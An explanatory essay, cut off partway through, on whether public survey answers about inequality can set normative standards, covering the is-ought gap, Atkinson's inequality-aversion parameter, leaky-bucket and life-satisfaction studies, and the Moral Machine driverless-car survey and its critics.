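# Whether public preferences about inequality can set the standard for what ought to be done

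## What preference data about inequality are, and what a standard is

Preference data about inequality are the answers people give, or the choices they make, when researchers ask them how a society should distribute income, health or wellbeing. Pollsters gather such data to describe public opinion, and economists gather them with questionnaires and laboratory experiments. Some economists also combine many people's answers into a share, a ranking or a number (aggregate preference data) and offer the result as a normative standard, which is a rule or number that specifies what a government, a health service or an automated system ought to do when it decides who gets what.

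In early January 2026, YouGov (2026), in its poll with *The Economist*, asked Americans whether the federal government should adopt policies to narrow the wealth gap between the country's richest and poorest people. Fifty-nine percent said it should and 21% said it should not. If the poll is accurate and other pollsters get the same result, does it follow that the government ought to narrow the gap?

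Even before any philosophical question arises, the answer gives little detail about what people want. In the same poll, 80% of respondents called the gap between rich and poor a very big or somewhat big problem, so a good number of people see a problem but stop short of asking the government to reduce it. The answer also leaves open how large the reduction should be. *Americans’ Views of Economic Inequality, Its Causes and Who Should Fix It* (Horowitz and Fry, 2026) draws on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 adults from August 2026. According to a local news report, *Pew survey finds most Americans see too much economic inequality* (2026), 61% said there is too much economic inequality, and 35% of that group, or roughly a fifth of all adults, said no amount of it is acceptable. Most of the people who want less inequality, then, have not said that they want none, and no one has asked them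 how much they would accept. Concern about inequality is nonetheless widespread. In Pew Research Center's *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World* (2025), a median of 54% of adults across 36 countries called the gap a very big problem.

### Wanting, choosing and judging

It is also unclear what a respondent reports when she ticks "should". A well-paid surgeon might say no to redistribution in a poll only because she would rather not pay more tax. If she were given money to divide between two strangers, with none for herself, she might split it equally. If she were then asked what pay rule a hospital ought to follow, and heard the arguments, she might say that long training deserves a higher salary. These answers do not contradict each other, because she has reported first what she wants for herself, then what she chooses for others, and then what she thinks a decision-maker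 ought to choose.

Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of this research, describe the mixture with a small formula. Let x be a distribution of money across a group. A person's overall satisfaction with x is

v(x) = u(her own share) + k × w(x)

where u is her self-interest, w is her ranking of whole distributions by how good they are for the group, and k is the importance she gives to that ranking relative to her own pocket. If she is one of the people who get paid, her choice blends u and w, and an observer cannot tell how much of each went in. If her own share stays the same whatever she picks, u is a constant and drops out. Her choice then follows w. Experimenters who want ethical preferences therefore often use an outside observer, someone who chooses for others and gains nothing from the choice. The trick depends on k being above zero,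 since a person who cares nothing for w could just as well answer at random, but Schokkaert and Tarroux find that people in this role do not seem to be choosing merely at random.

Large opinion surveys seldom take this precaution. The European Social Survey asks people whether the government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels, and a respondent can agree because she is poor, because she pities the poor, or because she holds a theory of justice. People on low incomes are more likely to support redistribution, which suggests that self-interest explains some of the support.

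Preferences free of self-interest can still be either quick reactions or settled views. An intuitive preference is what a person picks when she first sees a case, before anyone has asked her for a rule or for reasons. A considered judgement is what she says a decision-maker ought to choose once she has seen the rule, the consequences or the arguments. Schokkaert and Tarroux warn that the two may differ greatly, and they would like studies to give respondents more information and then question them again. They also note that people who had no firm opinion may just adopt the theory presented in the questionnaire.

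### From "is" to "ought"

Even if most people in a perfect sample said that the government should reduce the wealth gap, and they were impartial and had thought carefully about the question, it would not follow that the government ought to reduce it.

The reason goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who complained in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morals move without notice from stating what is the case to stating what ought to be. An "ought" is a new kind of claim, and whoever makes it must give a reason for it. An argument whose premises are all facts cannot validly conclude that something ought to be done.

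YouGov's question contains the word "should", which makes it easy to miss the gap between what people say the government should do and what it should do. The 59% figure is a fact about what Americans say. Anyone, including the 21% who answered the other way, can accept that fact and still deny, without contradiction, that the government should do anything about wealth.

Drawing a policy conclusion from the poll requires a further premise that contains an "ought", such as "Governments ought to do what most citizens say they should do." The argument is then valid, but much of the support for its conclusion comes from that premise rather than from the poll. Schokkaert and Tarroux write that a view about distributive justice does not become ethically acceptable just because a majority supports it.

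Three premises of this type are common. The *evidence* premise is that what many people judge to be just is some evidence of what is just, and that decision-makers ought to weigh it as such. The *authority* premise is that citizens have a right to decide how their society distributes things, whether or not they decide wisely. The *acceptance* premise is that a policy ought to be one that the people living under it can accept. Each premise calls for different data. The evidence premise calls for considered judgements, while the acceptance premise calls for the opinions people actually hold, including uninformed ones. For the authority premise, it is not clear that a sample of 2,000 people has any authority to decide for all citizens, even if the sample is representative.

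Schokkaert and Tarroux see two uses for public opinion. In a democracy, they argue, hardly anyone can put a theory of justice into practice without enough public support. This is a claim about feasibility, and it becomes the acceptance premise only when an "ought" is added. They also suggest using public judgements in reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. Philosophers have usually relied on their own intuitions for the judgements about cases, and the intuitions of a highly educated professor near the top of the income distribution may be unusual.

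Researchers can easily move from reporting public preferences to treating them as a standard without noticing. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 British adults how much it matters to help people at different levels of life satisfaction. They begin by saying that this is an ethical question with "no scientific answer", and that it is important for political decisions to know what the public thinks. In the conclusion, they present the survey results as "ethically grounded" weights for evaluating policy. They come closest to justifying this step in a footnote about regression methods, where they support the use of medians partly by "the proposition that the median voter's view should be decisive". This is a premise about whose view should have authority, and they do not defend it.

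### A formula that could serve as a standard

"Income differences should be reduced" is too vague to guide anybody. Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that people with quite different theories of justice could all agree to it. A usable standard has to rank particular distributions, including the awkward pairs in which one is more equal and the other richer. Economists do this with a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's income, health or wellbeing into a single score. The most common one comes from the British economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 paper on measuring inequality, much of which, according to the British Academy's memoir *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, he wrote sitting on a boat in Lake Ohrid:

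S = Σ y^(1−e) / (1−e), when e is not 1

S = Σ ln y, when e = 1

Here y is one person's income, Σ means the sum over everyone, and ln is the natural logarithm. A higher S means a better distribution. The inequality-aversion parameter, e, sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off.

To see how, ask what one extra dollar adds to S. The answer, from differentiating the formula, is y^(−e), the distributional weight of the person who receives the dollar. If one person has $10,000 and another has $40,000, the poorer person's weight is 4^e times the richer person's. At e = 0 a dollar counts the same for both. At e = 1 it counts four times as much for the poorer person, so a planner would let the richer one lose up to four dollars for the poorer one to gain a single dollar. At e = 3 the ratio is 64. (These ratios hold for small changes; as the incomes move, so do the weights.)

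The same two people illustrate how this affects a choice between whole distributions. Suppose a government can choose one of three outcomes, with incomes given in thousands of dollars.

| Incomes | S at e = 0 | S at e = 1 | S at e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 40 | **50** | 5.99 | −0.00531 |
| 15 and 32 | 47 | **6.17** | −0.00271 |
| 20 and 21 | 41 | 6.04 | **−0.00238** |

The numbers can be compared only within a column, and the minus signs result from dividing by 1−e. The top-ranked outcome changes with e. At e = 0, only the total matters, so the most unequal outcome ranks first. At e = 1, the middle outcome ranks first. At e = 3, the near-equal outcome does, although it gives the two people $9,000 less in total than the most unequal one. People in this example agree on all the facts about incomes and disagree only about e, which is why it is so tempting to let the public choose it.

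Any e above zero assumes the transfer principle, which says that moving income from a richer to a poorer person, without reversing their order, improves the distribution. Sattinger (2019) notes that economists credit the idea to Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920. If five people have incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, moving one unit from the person with 7 to the person with 4 gives 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13, which is better according to the principle. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that many people shown this case disagree, so a researcher who fits a positive e to their answers has already assumed the point they dispute. The formula also uses only incomes, so it treats a salary and a lottery win of the same size alike, though most people do not.

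If y measures wellbeing, three families of moral view can be placed on the scale of e. Utilitarians, following Jeremy Bentham, hold that the best distribution is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, which corresponds to e = 0. Prioritarians hold that a gain in wellbeing matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they take some positive, finite e. The worst-off-first view, which economists associate with John Rawls, ranks distributions only by the position of the worst-off person, and the formula approaches it as e grows without limit.

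The correspondence fails if y measures income, as it usually does in this research. A thousand dollars makes more difference to a poor person's life than to a rich person's, which gives a utilitarian a good reason to favour the poor. If wellbeing equals the logarithm of income, for example, the utilitarian's sum of wellbeing is Σ ln y. This is the formula at e = 1, reached without assuming any priority for the worse off.

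More generally, let wellbeing grow as y^(1−a), where a (between 0 and 1) measures how quickly money loses its usefulness, and let g be the extra priority a person gives to those with low wellbeing. Raising y^(1−a) to the power 1−g gives y^((1−a)(1−g)), so that

e = a + g − ag

A utilitarian who sets a at 0.75 and g at zero gets e = 0.75. So does a prioritarian who thinks an extra dollar is equally useful at any income and sets g at 0.75, and so does anyone who sets both at 0.5. They all rank every income distribution in the same order, so they would answer questions about income identically. Schokkaert and Tarroux accordingly conclude that such questions cannot rigorously separate utilitarians from prioritarians. Layard and Oparina note that economists typically attribute all of e to the declining usefulness of extra money.

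Only g is a moral matter. How fast money loses its usefulness is a factual question, on which the public may be wrong and researchers can collect better evidence than a poll provides.

Layard and Oparina try to avoid the problem by asking about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, which leaves money out. This helps, but perhaps less than it seems to, because a respondent may picture the step from 2 to 3 as a bigger change in someone's life than the step from 9 to 10, and so rate it higher without giving the unhappy any moral priority. Layard and Oparina assume that the steps are equal, and cite findings that people's repeated answers vary by similar amounts all along the scale. But those findings are about how people rate their own lives, and applying them here also assumes that people imagine others' lives in equal steps.

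### From a question to a decision

Getting from a survey to a decision takes five steps: a question, an answer, an aggregate of the answers, a standard and a decision rule. Layard and Oparina's study includes all five.

The *question* was how important it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from various starting levels, with going from 2 to 3 set at 100. Each respondent's *answer* was a set of seven numbers. Layard and Oparina used medians as the *aggregate*, and the median for going from 8 to 9 was 50. Using means instead raises the estimate of e from 0.48 to 0.62. Schokkaert and Tarroux think that using the average, median or majority answer directly is tempting but not yet justified.

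The medians become a *standard* when somebody says that a government ought to value a point of life satisfaction at those rates. This is the step that needs a premise about evidence, authority or acceptance, so more data alone cannot justify it. The last step is a *decision rule*. Layard and Oparina illustrate one, which is to choose, of two policies that cost the same, the one with the larger weighted benefit. Suppose one policy lifts 1,000 people from 2 to 3 on the life satisfaction scale and the other lifts 1,500 people from 8 to 9. A plain count favours the second policy, but weighting by the public's medians favours the first, by 100,000 to 75,000.

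## How survey answers become a measure of inequality aversion

Layard and Oparina asked people to state their weights outright. Most economists who estimate e instead describe a gain in equality that requires giving something up, ask who would still want it, and infer the value of e that would make a person want it. They take the social welfare function as given and treat e as the only unknown. Their estimates differ widely, although well-made questions should produce roughly the same number if this assumption is right. For income alone, Layard and Oparina cite one group of studies with estimates between 0.1 and 0.5 and another with estimates from 1 to more than 3.

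### The leaky bucket

In 1975 the American economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost on the way, because administration costs money and people who pay more tax may work less. The most leakage a person would accept indicates how much she cares about equality.

Atkinson's formula makes this exact. Taking one euro from someone with income r lowers S by r^(−e). If a share s of that euro reaches someone with income p, S rises by s × p^(−e). The loss and the gain cancel out when

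s = (p / r)^e

A person with a higher e will therefore accept a smaller s.

Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, tried this on the Finnish public. In 2006 they mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 people, and 45% replied. One item proposed raising taxes on people with more than 3,300 euros of disposable income a month to benefit people with less than 800. Respondents read that high earners might work less and that administration would absorb some of the money. They also read how much of every 100 euros would reach the poorer group, which was 50, 25, 6 or 1.50 euros depending on the version they received.

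These amounts correspond to four values of e. An income of 3,300 euros is 4.125 times an income of 800 euros, so the poorer person's weight is 4.125^e times the richer person's. The break-even share is therefore 1/4.125^e. The last three columns give the Finns' answers in percent.

| e | Weight of the poorer person | Euros per 100 that must arrive | Yes | No | Cannot say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
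| 0.5 | 2.0 | 49 | 29.6 | 36.3 | 34.1 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 24 | 28.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 |
| 2 | 17 | 5.9 | 23.1 | 45.5 | 31.4 |
| 3 | 70 | 1.4 | 23.5 | 44.1 | 32.4 |

Among people who gave an opinion, 55% said no even when half the money arrived, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo place the median e below 0.5. That holds for this group, but it is less clear what to do with the third of respondents who could not say. Later in the analysis, they treat these respondents as indifferent. But then the median respondent is indifferent at all four amounts, which would give her four different values of e at once. Many of the people who could not say probably just had no view.

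The amount that reached the poor also had oddly little effect on support. Cutting it from 50 euros to 1.50 lowered support by only six percentage points. Nearly a quarter of those who saw the smallest amount were willing to take 100 euros from high earners to get 1.50 to the poor. By the formula, these people have an e of about 3 or more. A simpler explanation is that they were answering a question about taxing the rich and paid little attention to the leak. Some opponents may likewise have been rejecting a tax on the rich without paying much attention to the leak. Each person saw only one amount, so we can't check who would have answered differently if the amount had changed.

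### Choosing between two societies

The same Finns also chose between two wage distributions, one more equal and the other richer on average, which Pirttilä and Uusitalo presented as alternative outcomes of wage negotiations. In the more equal one, a low earner made 1,570 euros a month, a middle earner 2,340 and a high earner 3,480. These figures resembled actual Finnish wages, but respondents did not know this. Pirttilä and Uusitalo set the wages in the other distribution so that a person with a particular e should find the two equally good. Each respondent's choice was based on the same e as their bucket question.

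This time most people chose equality in every version, from 72% at e = 0.5 to 58% at e = 3. In the e = 3 version, only 19% chose the alternative, which would have given the low earner 30 euros a month less, the middle earner 240 more and the high earner 860 more. The median e therefore appears to be above 3, although the same people's previous answers had implied a median below 0.5.

The real gap may be wider, because the wages in the questionnaire do not quite match the values of e assigned to them. In the e = 1 version, the unequal alternative was 1,280, 2,580 and 5,190. The logarithms of the three wages add up to 23.27 in the more equal distribution and 23.56 in the unequal one, so a respondent with an e of 1 should prefer the unequal one instead of being indifferent. She would be indifferent only with an e close to 2. Pirttilä and Uusitalo seem to have raised the median wage by 10% where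 their formula requires raising the mean. Correcting this would raise every threshold by about one.

A person's answer to the bucket question also did little to predict her answer about wages. Of the people who supported the transfer, 72% preferred the more equal wages, as did 63% of those who opposed it. Pirttilä and Uusitalo write in the abstract of the version published in 2010 that the estimates "depend dramatically on how inequality aversion is measured". Estimates from earlier classroom experiments also differed by type of question. Students in two countries who answered bucket questions had a median e between 0.1 and 0.2, while Swedish students who compared whole societies had a median between 1 and 2.

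Lara and Shores, in *Measuring Preferences for Income Equality and Income Mobility*, used a more elaborate comparison in the United States in 2021. Their respondents chose between two future societies with randomly drawn average incomes for the bottom fifth, the middle three-fifths and the top fifth, and a randomly drawn chance that a child born at the bottom would move up. The random draws address a weakness of plain opinion questions, where a person who likes equality may still answer no because she thinks equal societies are poorer. On average, respondents would give up $4,414 of average middle income to raise average bottom income by $1,000. The middle group is three times the size of the bottom one, so if respondents kept this in mind, which is doubtful, they accepted a loss of about $13 for every dollar gained. This is equivalent to accepting a bucket that leaks 92%, whereas the Finns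 turned down one that leaks half.

### Why the same people gave different answers

One possible explanation is that people prefer to leave things as they are. The bucket question proposes a change to an unequal status quo, while the wage question presents the more equal distribution first, which makes it look like the starting point. A respondent who dislikes change would refuse the transfer and keep the more equal wages, and so would appear to have a low e in the bucket question and a high e in the wage question. Schokkaert and Tarroux think this may contribute, but note that studies with quite different wording find a similar gap. They also ask whether attachment to the status quo deserves any weight. A libertarian might say it does, because it respects what people already own, while someone else might call it bias.

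The bucket question is also about tax, and it mentions that high earners may work less, which could remind respondents that effort deserves a reward. Wages, by contrast, may look like the result of bargaining. Pirttilä and Uusitalo think it plausible that Finns support fair pay but not unconditional transfers to people who are not working. Respondents' own financial interest also seems to matter more in the tax question. Only 10% of those who would have paid for the transfer supported it, compared with 40% of those who would have received it. In the wage question, 62% of those who would have earned less under the more equal distribution still preferred it.

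Distrust of government is another possible explanation. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe experiments in which information about rising inequality made Americans more worried about it but hardly more willing to support redistributive policies. Getting them to think about how government works did affect their support, which suggests that some people want less inequality but doubt that the state can deliver it. Schokkaert and Tarroux add that distrust is a bigger problem in the United States than in Europe, so it may explain less about Finland. Lara and Shores warn that a person can prefer an equal distribution without wanting anyone to redistribute.

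The difference may also arise because the bucket question states the loss ("only 25 EUR can be spent"), while respondents to the wage question have to calculate what equality costs. Pirttilä and Uusitalo did not vary the reason for the leak or how visible it was, so their survey cannot separate these explanations.

If people overlook a cost that no one points out to them, a better question would give a better estimate of e. But if they care about how inequality is reduced, and would accept in wage bargaining what they reject in a tax reform, then no single e describes their view, however good the question. Pirttilä and Uusitalo lean towards this second explanation. They suggest that society probably needs different values of e in different situations, but they give no rule for matching a value to a policy. Without such a rule, an official who can choose the value could count a poor person's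 euro as worth either twice or 70 times as much as a rich person's.

### Rating gains directly

Layard and Oparina hoped to avoid complicated choices. YouGov ran their survey in August 2025. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction and read how the rest of the country answers. They also read that public money can help both people who are struggling and people who are doing well, but that budgets are limited. They then turned seven dials to rate each one-point step in life satisfaction, from 3 to 4 up to 9 to 10.

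Layard and Oparina fixed the value of the step from 2 to 3 at 100, rather than the step from 0 to 1, because only about 1% of people in the UK rate their lives below 2 and such lives are hard to imagine. Since 100 is also the top of the scale, respondents could not rate any other step as more important.

Layard and Oparina estimate e from the dials using each person's weight in the formula, y^(−e). On logarithmic scales, these weights fall along a straight line with a slope of −e. They fit this line to all the individual ratings by median regression, which limits the influence of a few extreme answers, and get e = 0.48. A person then contributes to S roughly the square root of her life satisfaction. The table compares the median ratings with the formula's weights at e = 0.48, with the first step set at 100 in both rows.

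| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rating | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Formula, e = 0.48 | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |

The curve fits well at both ends but is up to ten points too low in the middle. The estimate also depends slightly on technical choices. For example, Layard and Oparina dropped 353 ratings of zero because zero has no logarithm, and handling them another way gives 0.42.

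A bigger problem is that many people did not understand the question. Afterwards, 21% said it made no sense to them at all, and in this group e was −0.10. Among the 16% who found it very difficult, e was −0.09. Both figures are close to zero because these respondents tended to give every step the same rating. Among the 27% to whom the question made complete sense, e was 0.61. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate how averse to inequality the public is.

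That inference is fair if identical ratings mean that a respondent gave up. But a utilitarian would also give identical ratings, because she thinks a point of wellbeing counts the same whoever gains it. She might add that asking whose point matters more makes no sense to her, so a respondent who ticks "not at all" could be confused or could be objecting. Excluding these respondents would also change who counts as the public, because graduates found the question considerably clearer than people with little formal education did.

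The make-up of the sample may push e the other way. The sample matched the UK population by age, gender, social grade and ethnicity, but it was less happy. In the sample, 20% rated their lives at 4 or below and 10% at 9 or 10. The text that respondents read put the UK shares at about 5% and 25%. Happier respondents were less averse to inequality, with an e of 0.14 among those who rated their lives at 10 and 0.53 among those at 2 or below. A sample as happy as the country would therefore probably have produced a lower e.

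Layard and Oparina remark that their result is not far from what bucket questions produce for income, but an e for income should be higher, because it also reflects the declining usefulness of money. If g is 0.48 and a is, say, 0.75, then e = a + g − ag gives 0.87 for income. Someone with that e would support the Finnish tax reform as long as about 30 of every 100 euros reached the recipients. Most Finns with an opinion rejected it even when 50 did. Unless Britons and Finns differ greatly, or an extra euro is almost as useful to the rich as to the poor, at least one of the two methods is not measuring what it is supposed to.

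The UK Treasury's guidance on appraising policies makes life satisfaction an implicit goal, and evaluators currently count a one-point gain the same whoever receives it. Layard and Oparina intend the new weights to change that, so that spending "reflects the values of the population". Since e barely differs between the four UK nations, they think one set of weights could serve all four.

### Gambling with other people's lives

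Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues also studied life satisfaction in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), but they inferred the weights from gambles. They recruited 300 UK adults online, with quotas for age, sex and party, a sample they call quasi-representative in the 2026 journal version. Respondents read about five imaginary people, from person A, who loves her job, her family and her sport, to person E, who is too unwell to work, struggles with bills and always feels lonely. The median respondent rated the five lives at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

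Respondents then chose between two policies, as if they were policymakers. The first would give everybody the same life, such as C. The second would lift some people to B and drop the rest to D. Respondents knew that it would affect them too, but not whether they would get B or D. The chance of getting D started at 1 in 2. If they refused the second policy, the chance fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million.

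If she is indifferent when the chance of the worse life is p, the drop must matter to her (1−p)/p times as much as the rise. Cooper and colleagues set p at the logarithmic midpoint between the last chance she refused and the first she accepted. If she refused 1 in 5 and accepted 1 in 10, p is about 0.14 and the ratio is 6.1. The median ratio was also 6.1 in each of the three gambles that did not involve death. The list of odds is coarse, so holding out for one more step, and accepting only at 1 in 100, would raise her ratio from 6.1 to 30.6.

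Averaging each person's gambles first lowers the median ratio to 4.0. If each two-point step up the scale is worth a quarter of the one below it, the step from 8 to 10 is worth 1/64 of the step from 2 to 4. If the lower step is worth 100, the upper one is worth about 2. Layard and Oparina report that other ways of combining the same answers raise the upper step's value to between 7 and 13, and that in their own data it is above 50. In the formula, a value of 2 corresponds to an e of about 3.5, and 13 to about 1.8.

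| What respondents did | Study | Inequality in | Median e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or refused a leaky transfer | Pirttilä and Uusitalo | Income | below 0.5 |
| Chose between two wage distributions | Pirttilä and Uusitalo | Wages | above 3 |
| Rated gains on dials | Layard and Oparina | Life satisfaction | 0.48 |
| Gambled on behalf of a population | Cooper and colleagues | Life satisfaction | about 1.8 to 3.5 |

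The choice between 0.48 and 3.5 greatly changes how much weight gains to worse-off people get. A small gain for someone whose life satisfaction is 2 counts about twice as much as the same gain for someone at 8 if the value is 0.48, and 128 times as much if it is 3.5.

Some of the difference probably arises because people tend to treat a tiny risk as larger than it is, which makes them look more averse to bad outcomes. Cooper and colleagues found that, without any correction for this, the median respondent would give up the actual UK distribution of life satisfaction, which averages 7.45, for one in which everybody is at 5.69. That is a sacrifice of 1.76 points. If people inflate small chances as much as the median participant in an earlier experiment did, the sacrifice is at most 0.74 points. This correction involves a lot of guesswork, because Cooper and colleagues found no measurements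 of how people weigh chances below 1 in 100.

Answers to questions about gambles also reflect attitudes to risk. Respondents who avoided risks for themselves tended to avoid them for society too (the correlation was 0.62), so part of what looks like concern about inequality may be caution. Respondents' politics made no detectable difference to their answers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about wellbeing do not provoke the partisan reactions that questions about money do. In Lara and Shores' American data, which are about money, Democrats would give up $1,220 more of average income than Republicans for the same reduction in inequality.

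Cooper and colleagues would like governments to report an inequality-adjusted figure for national wellbeing instead of the simple average. They are more cautious than Layard and Oparina about other uses of the numbers. They leave the choice of which version of the measure to adopt to ethical discussion and research on building consensus, and they hold that no calculation of this kind should override human rights. They also advise that any system that needs such numbers should run under human supervision, perhaps permanently.

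### Whether people accept the formula

Everyone who estimates e assumes that people would use the formula if they could and differ only about the value of e. Amiel and Cowell (1999) tested some of the formula's assumptions on students. Schokkaert and Tarroux summarise the results for 620 of them, in Bonn, Koblenz, Stockholm, London and Tel Aviv. The students read about an imaginary country, Alfaland, that was considering two economic programmes. One would lead to incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and the other to 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13. The students had to say which programme would make the community better off.

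The transfer principle favours the second, and 47% of the students agreed with it on numerical questions like this one. Amiel and Cowell then described the same kind of transfer in words and invited the students to change their earlier answers. Only 33% agreed with the principle when it was put in words, and few changed their earlier answers.

The students who disagreed need not have been confused, because narrowing the gap between two people does not necessarily make a society more equal. The transfer brings the second and third persons closer together, but it also widens the gap between the poorest person and the second from 3 to 4. Someone who worries most about the poorest person, and who thinks that falling further behind makes her life worse even when her income stays the same, has a reason to prefer the first programme. *Does the Gini index represent* (2024), a paper on a common measure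 of inequality, gives another reason, which is that the person in the middle pays for such a transfer while the richest people contribute nothing.

The formula cannot represent this reasoning. It adds up one term per person, so whether it favours the transfer depends only on the two people whose incomes change, whatever the other three earn. Every e above zero favours the second programme. To fit an e to a student who chose the first, an economist would have to give her a negative one, which would describe a person who worries about the poorest as someone who likes inequality. The same student would very likely approve of a transfer from the richest to the poorest, as almost everybody in these studies did, but no negative e would favour that transfer.

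Many students also rejected the more basic assumption that a society becomes better off when one person's income rises and nobody else's falls. Only 54% agreed when the question was put in numbers, and 55% when it was put in words. Students objected mainly when the extra money went to someone near the top, and Schokkaert and Tarroux again think the reason is concern for the relative position of the poor. In the formula, by contrast, an extra dollar raises S no matter who receives it.

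Some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaire. *Measurement of income inequality re-examined* reports a repeat of it with 132 sociology and economics students in Poland. Interviews with some of the students revealed several problems that had led them to answer inconsistently. The verbal question could also have lowered agreement, because one of the possible answers was that the relative position of other people had changed as well, so no one could say which programme was better. A student who had never thought of this objection could still tick it. However, Schokkaert and Tarroux list several other studies in which large numbers of people reject the same assumptions, and they regard the finding as very robust.

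It cannot explain the Finnish survey, though. The tax reform there would have moved money from the top tenth to the bottom tenth, which is close to the one kind of transfer that nearly all the students approved of. The Finns who turned it down must have objected to something else, such as the leak, the tax or the government that would collect it. The problem affects the dials more, because Layard and Oparina asked how important it is to lift someone from 4 to 5 without specifying who else is at 2. Respondents whose answer depends on who would be left behind could not express that.

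## What people choose and what they say should be chosen

A questionnaire can even leave out the answer most people would have given. In the best-known case, a study of deaths rather than incomes, millions of people appeared to want driverless cars to spare executives before homeless people.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should kill. In each scenario, the car's brakes have failed, and it will hit one of two groups depending on whether it stays on course or swerves. Visitors saw a drawing of both outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred. Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these choices.

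Each group had one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that included babies, doctors, criminals and dogs. Visitors judged 13 accidents per session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve covered six contrasts: gender, age, fitness, social status, the number of lives, and humans against pets. The site also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

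Because of this random variation, Awad and colleagues could work out how much each attribute counted. They used a statistic called the average marginal component effect, which is a difference between two probabilities. For status it is

P(user spares the higher-status group) − P(user spares the lower-status group)

averaged over all the combinations of the other attributes. A user always had to spare exactly one of the groups, so the two probabilities add up to 1. For age the difference was 0.49, which means that users spared the young about three times in four. If status had made no difference on average, its effect would be zero.

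The largest effects favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and young people over old. Users also preferred to spare women, fit people and people of higher status, which Awad and colleagues describe as weaker but clear effects. In most countries, the effect of status was between roughly 0.2 and 0.5. An effect of 0.3 means that users spare the executive 65 times in 100 and the homeless person 35 times. This average does not show how many people have the preference. The same effect could arise if everybody leaned slightly towards executives, or if 30% of users always spared them and the other 70% ignored status.

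The preference for higher-status characters was stronger in countries with more unequal incomes. Across 98 countries, its rank correlation with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, was about 0.4. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who meet inequality every day may come to accept it, or that a country's norms may affect both how much income inequality it tolerates and how its people value lives. A correlation between countries isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

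Visitors chose to take part, and those who filled in a survey about themselves were mostly men, mostly in their twenties or thirties, and mostly college-educated. This skew seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since almost all the effects kept their direction and order when Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population.

Awad and colleagues tell policymakers not to treat the data on these preferences as the final word, and they note that a German ethics commission had already rejected distinctions based on personal features. But they also hope that people will decide together what is right and make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". The clicks could guide machines in this way only if they expressed what people think a car ought to do.

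### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubted that people's choices in the Moral Machine showed what they thought a car should do. The Moral Machine used a forced choice, in which every option treated people unequally. A visitor who thought a car should ignore gender still had to choose whether it killed the man or the woman.

To test whether this mattered, Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should be programmed, taking one attribute at a time. They randomly assigned 1,129 to a forced choice between two groups, and the results closely matched the Moral Machine's. For example, 87.7% would save women over men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally, and 97.9% did so when the attribute was gender.

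These two figures come from different people, so they do not show anyone changing her mind. But random assignment makes the groups comparable, and if both figures hold for the whole population, at least 85.6% of people would save the woman when forced to choose and would also rather have the car ignore gender. These preferences are consistent. People may use gender only to break a tie that the questionnaire has forced on them, and it would be a mistake to program a car with that tie-breaker.

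Bigman and Gray illustrate this with race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the site had asked people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but it would not follow that people want to share the road with racist cars.

The words "treat equally" may have made the third option too attractive, because the other two options mentioned killing and this one did not. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore changed it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% would spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

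In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on people's age, gender and status, and 89.9% of participants rejected it. This result is weaker than it looks because the study was itself a forced choice. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but ignore gender and status could not choose such a car, and would probably have voted with the majority.

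### What the site's users said about their own choices

The Moral Machine's creators accept that the method affects the answer, but they think that Bigman and Gray's method has a bias of its own. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), propose another description of equal treatment, on which the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". This is as accurate as Bigman and Gray's wording and much less appealing. They also point out that the more neutral wording in the second study lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. (The sample changed too, so the wording may not explain all of the drop.)

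They add that users could have expressed a belief in equality on the original site. A user who thought age should not count could have followed some other rule, such as never swerving, and if millions of people had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero. They are right about the total, but each visitor clicking through cartoons of accidents would have had to invent a strategy that nobody had mentioned and stick to it.

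Awad and colleagues' best evidence is previously unpublished data from one part of the site. After judging 13 accidents, users could open a page with a slider for each of the nine attributes and correct the site's estimate of their preferences. To say that young and old lives should count equally, for example, a user would move the age slider to the middle. More than 99% of those who opened the page moved at least one slider, so the researchers had both the choices and the stated views of 585,531 people.

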